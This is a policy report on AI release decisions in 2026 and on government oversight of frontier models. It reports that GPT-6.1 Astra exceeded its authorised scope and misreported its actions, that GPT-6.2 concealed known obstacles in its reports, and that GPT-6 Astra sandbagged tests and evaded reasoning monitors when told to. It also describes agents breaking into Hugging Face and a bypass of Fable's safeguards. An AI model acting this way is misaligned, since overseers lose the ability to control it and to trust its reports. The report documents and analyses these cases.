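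OpenAI has since published system cards on launch day for both of its main flagship releases of autumn 2026, and California law now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI tests Astra models before its own staff use them, and monitors them for unauthorised actions after release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly held back models. But models now come out closer together. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with an upgrade in October, at most two months later, so it could not have given the upgrade the six months it gave GPT-4.

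The main release decisions of 2026 came close together:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Begins a staged release of GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Launches Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
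| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

### Mythos first, then Fable

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model from the public, so its decision was stricter than its written policy.

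The danger was real, though perhaps narrower than the publicity suggested. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. During the delay, Anthropic prepared safeguards and software makers fixed flaws. Two months is not long for either, since many organisations take longer than that to install fixes. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July.

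Competition did not prevent the delay, although OpenAI had been selling models it rated High for cybersecurity since February. A restricted release hurts a company less than a cancellation, because it can still impress investors and win large customers. But the safeguards seem to hurt the company commercially. When OpenAI compared its model with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it noted that Fable's score left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If Anthropic's safeguards caused those switches, Anthropic had fewer results to show buyers because of them.

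### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer after an incident of its own, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Shortly after the incident, early results suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out.

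OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept a large training run for a future version of Astra on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments on hold for longer.

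Pausing training is a stronger step than delaying a launch, because a company that only delays its launch can keep improving the model and catch up later. But the pause was short and partial. On 1 September OpenAI announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had prudently required some protections while the rating was still uncertain, but it never had to change a launch plan to keep its framework's promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards.

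Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September, starting with a limited group of businesses, and compares the approach to Anthropic's with Mythos. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Altman said that meeting the safety and alignment standards had taken some extra time. OpenAI put the delay at several weeks.

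OpenAI accepted this delay when it had commercial reasons to hurry. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that the company was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. The delay is good evidence that a company can postpone a release under competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks and after an embarrassing incident.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told it to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI released it anyway because it was much less likely to break security rules without being told to. OpenAI based that judgement on tests of the model's behaviour, some of which a model could recognise as tests.

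### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then sped up its releases, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the September pace "breakneck speed". Its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite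 Meet the Bar'*, reported that it would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Jain connected these faults to GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence, a strength that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps working when it hits an obstacle, but that persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is a security restriction. Safety and product quality partly conflicted here, whereas they overlap when a chatbot misinforms customers. Competition to build the most capable agent could therefore have pushed OpenAI towards the less safe choice.

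Internal standards are the simplest explanation for why it decided otherwise. Jain gave specific test results as the reason, and the company gave up an improvement to its best product. OpenAI had also promised after the flattery episode to let behaviour problems block a launch. But it had published no pass mark for these two evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better one would have passed.

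The Hugging Face incident probably helped to set that standard. In both cases the worry was that a model would do things nobody had authorised. That tendency matters more when the model can also find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. After the incident, OpenAI said that models with these capabilities needed a very high standard of alignment. OpenAI would also have found a second such failure much harder to excuse after publicly dealing with the first.

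Public alarm may have added to the pressure. Several AI executives had supported slowing development earlier in the autumn, and Beaumont described the cancellation as part of a broader push within the industry. It would have been a bad time for OpenAI to launch a model that its own staff considered unusually deceptive. But alarm does not explain why OpenAI stopped this particular model, since it went ahead with others. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper everyday version, at its DevDay conference. OpenAI also published a system card for another version, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

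AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and a company that had just cancelled a model could argue more convincingly that it didn't need strict regulation. The meeting could explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the decision itself. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, but this is only weak evidence against a planned announcement, since companies sometimes give newspapers stories on purpose. DevDay was also the next day, and developers who saw a GPT-6.1 Sol would have asked what had happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

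OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it might appear. It still had a competitive product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old and which OpenAI had described as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation, but Sonnet is its mid-range line and did not directly replace anything OpenAI had withdrawn. The timing is not evidence that either company was reacting to the other, because a launch takes longer than a day to prepare.

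The evidence suggests that OpenAI applied a real safety standard, which a recent incident had made stricter, and that it could do so without much commercial harm. Politics may have influenced the announcement. A cancellation would be a harder test of the standard if a rival had a clearly better model and OpenAI had nothing new to sell.

### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some employees thought both companies were doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk rose sharply, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

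Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not dismiss the warning. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Both can be true if the danger comes mainly from future models. A release process that examines one model at a time may therefore not satisfy critics like Coxon, because each release can be acceptable by itself while bringing the company closer to a model that nobody knows how to control.

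By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of its safety reports and so knew how the company documented its tests. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). The training pause and the cancellation support that reply, but they don't refute Robinson's criticism, because a company can stop an obviously unsuitable model and still discourage staff from raising less obvious problems.

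People who resign give up pay and influence, so their concern is probably sincere, though they may still be wrong about the risk. A resignation can also raise the safety bar by making it harder for the company to recruit. On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would have more trouble hiring, but fewer people inside would object when a launch date was close. Boeing's engineers raised concerns about MCAS, but the aircraft still went into service because the concerns did not reach anyone who would act on them. Whether it is better to stay therefore depends on how seriously executives take internal objections.

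### What changed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better flagship.

The new model was at least as capable in dangerous areas. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement, though an internal model may have reached that level earlier. In its framework, OpenAI compares the level to giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant.

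OpenAI tightened the safeguards against hacking, which also block some legitimate security research, according to Newsroom America. It released everything else to paying users and developers on the first day, without the limited first stage that GPT-6 Astra had. Astra's price per word fell by 20% for both input and output. OpenAI advertised a score 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research, so neither company treated such a milestone as a reason to stop.

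OpenAI measured both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 against GPT-6 Astra, so the two can be compared indirectly. GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks. OpenAI therefore seems to have mostly repaired the more dangerous fault.

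GPT-6.2 made less progress on honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a section on "blocker deception", reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. For example, an agent might say that it had finished a program without mentioning that one part never ran. GPT-6.1 had also done worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, which was one of the two published reasons for cancelling it, so that reason still applied in some form to its replacement. The new fault may have been milder or rarer, since hiding an obstacle is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether that was the case or OpenAI had lowered its bar.

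OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. To compensate, it changed which requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz says only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found misaligned behaviour too. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model needs to be safer and its good behaviour in tests is becoming less informative. He also credits OpenAI for openly admitting that Astra had reached High for self-improvement.

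Some early users complained instead that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments too soon and wrote confusing summaries, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. If OpenAI had made the models less persistent to stop them overstepping, that would explain why they gave up early, but not why they got stuck in loops.

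OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last three or four days before launch. If those changes affected the model and not only the software around it, OpenAI had at most four days to repeat any safety tests that those changes could have invalidated. That is about as little time as some testers had in 2025.

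## Government power over AI releases

Governments leave most of each release decision to the developer, so OpenAI could keep secret the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. But governments have begun to take back some of that control. A government can require a company to publish its safety bar, require it to keep to the bar it published, or set the bar itself and block releases that fall short. Several American states have passed laws that do the first two. In June 2026, without any new law, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

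### What the laws require

| Law | In force | What a large developer must publish | How the government enforces it | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Fines up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
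| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Mainly reports to the regulator, with some public summaries | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they test for catastrophic capabilities, what thresholds they use and how they protect model weights. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York modelled the RAISE Act on SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents.

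Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315 is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without an audit, a state relies mainly on a company's own account of whether it followed its framework. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the reliability of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

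None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety for models. A company could publish a framework that tolerates a 50% rate of dishonesty on a test, as xAI did, and still comply. Legislators have tried to go further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents, including OpenAI, argued that it would drive companies out of the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act, but dropped it and accepted much smaller fines in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul. In California, at least, the fear of losing an industry probably helped keep the state from setting its own bar, although the state still made companies disclose theirs.

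The EU went further than the states. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to define acceptable risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that definition. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million, while a $1 million fine in California would be negligible for a company that size. But each signatory still proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

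### Can a company lower its own bar?

California law allows a company to weaken its safety framework. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, so pointing out that competitors weakened their frameworks first would seem to be enough. The law may also allow a company to release a model under a weaker framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, though a court might hold the company to the old version until it published the new one.

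Under the EU code, a company that changes its framework has to record what changed and why, and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days. It must still be able to show that its models' risks are acceptable. A company could therefore lower its bar in Europe too, but it would have to tell a regulator that has the power to object.

Anthropic kept some freedom under SB 53 in another way, by separating its legally required policy from its voluntary one. In December 2025 it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet the law, and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The promise was in the voluntary policy, so California could not fine Anthropic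 for breaking it. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which could cover claims about a voluntary policy.

The first public dispute about compliance followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which the company rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and was meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Before 2026 the dispute would have been only about OpenAI's sincerity, not about whether it had broken the law. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous wording itself and was the first to interpret it.

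The clearest practical change is that SB 53 requires a report on a new frontier model by the time it is released. Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and could now be fined for such a delay if the model was large enough for the law to cover.

### The June executive order

The White House had planned a stricter federal scheme than the one it adopted. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before it was due to take place. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders stopped the signing. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) likewise attributes the postponement to Trump's worry that such a policy could weaken the country's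 technological lead. The version he signed twelve days later cut the period for government access before a release from 90 days to 30.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety measure, because the people involved gave that reason at the time and the change followed within two weeks. However, the competition was between countries, and the weakened measure was a voluntary review.

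The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release, and it states that nothing in the section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

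The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat considered the order a good basis for regulation but thought participation should have been compulsory. Within days, the government showed that it could compel a company without changing the order.

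### Anthropic's models withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and gave a few cyber defence partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

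According to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had little to gain from a ban.

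Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws. It also says that in the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published a reply. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, which makes its description of the flaws more credible.

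The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to.

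On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and fix security problems. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them.

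### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when officials asked it to limit the launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The request came out of talks with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

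OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It instead began with around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

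OpenAI received a request, not an order, but it came soon after the government had shut down its main rival's best model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic now serves as an implicit threat to every developer. The centre is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 launched.

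### Did the government treat the rivals alike?

The delays were of similar length, but the government was much harder on Anthropic. After Anthropic had launched Fable, the government threatened prosecution and cut off customers who had already started to rely on the model. OpenAI got a request in advance and could prepare. Its GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws as Fable, stayed on sale throughout.

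There may have been a good reason for the difference. Fable's underlying model was better at hacking than any other available model, so a hole in its safeguards could expose more than a hole in GPT-5.5's. An official who learned of one bypass might reasonably have feared worse ones would follow. Anthropic concedes that someone will probably find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

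Critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously alarmed by the model and thought they were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The feud makes this plausible, but the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no feud, two weeks later, and it restored Anthropic's models within three weeks. An administration that wanted to harm Anthropic could have made the process last much longer. It is easier to show that the government treated companies unequally than to show why.

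### The framework stays secret

Agencies finished the voluntary framework around the executive order's 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to a few basics, including the framework's text, who the trusted partners are and the government's legal authority.

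On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice, so it is an odd one to apply to finished rules that AI companies are supposed to follow.

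The only public criteria are therefore those in the executive order, which says that hacking ability determines which models the scheme covers and that the review lasts up to 30 days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Preventing such sharing could directly affect safety, because the UK AI Security Institute tests American models before release and has found problems in them.

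### Does secret control make releases safer?

The best argument for secrecy applies to the tests. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers would learn which abilities officials worry about most. Spy agencies may also know about threats they can't discuss. Case-by-case control is also fast. A legislature would have needed months to respond to Amazon's report, and by then an attacker could have used the same technique.

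The government also got both companies to give it early access, Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard, and OpenAI to spend 12 more days testing with a small group. No state law could have forced any of this, because state laws only require companies to follow their own frameworks.

But a company can't aim for a safety bar if it doesn't know what the bar requires. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic did what a cautious developer should do by having its model tested and getting approval, but lost the model three days after launch. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Under such a system, a company may benefit more from good relations with the White House than from better safeguards. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model and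 approve that of a rival in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but people outside the process couldn't easily detect it.

Secrecy could also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and within days every customer had lost the model. The next company to find a small flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell anyone. California avoided a similar mistake when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving instead of suspending every recalled car.

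Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an interest in predictable rules, but its distinction between the power to block a release and the process for doing so is useful. The FDA keeps drug companies' trade secrets confidential while publishing the standard a drug has to meet. The White House could likewise keep its benchmark classified and publish who decides, how long they have, what reasons they must give and how a company can appeal.

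The government raised the bar applied to two releases, but there is much less evidence that this made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone with an older model could have found the flaws that prompted the shutdown, so the 19-day shutdown did little to improve safety. The GPT-5.6 delay may have been more useful because OpenAI kept testing, but neither the company nor the government has said whether the extra time uncovered a serious problem.

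### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that licensing tends to protect established companies from new ones. It cites Europe, where it says heavy regulation has delayed products and discouraged investment.

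A delay before release shortens a technical lead less than this suggests, because the company can keep developing its next model while it waits. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and the government reviews every model for a month. The public then gets each American model a month later, so the lead in released products falls from six months to five. The loss doesn't grow with each new model unless the reviews also hold up research, or cost companies so much revenue that they have to spend less on it.

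Losing foreign customers is a more serious worry. The June order cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else, without warning. A bank in Paris or Seoul that has lost a model overnight has a reason to consider a Chinese model whose weights it can download and keep. Unpredictable control is probably worse for these buyers than strict control, because they can plan around a known 30-day review.

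By Anthropic's account, the order also did little to keep dangerous abilities from China, because Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. But if a future American model could do something that no Chinese model can, releasing it with weak safeguards would give China's intelligence services access to it. A strict bar would then help protect the American lead.

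Chinese developers also face government review. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These checks are largely about political content, so they show little about how China would treat a model that is good at hacking. But they show that companies can remain competitive while a government reviews their products before release.
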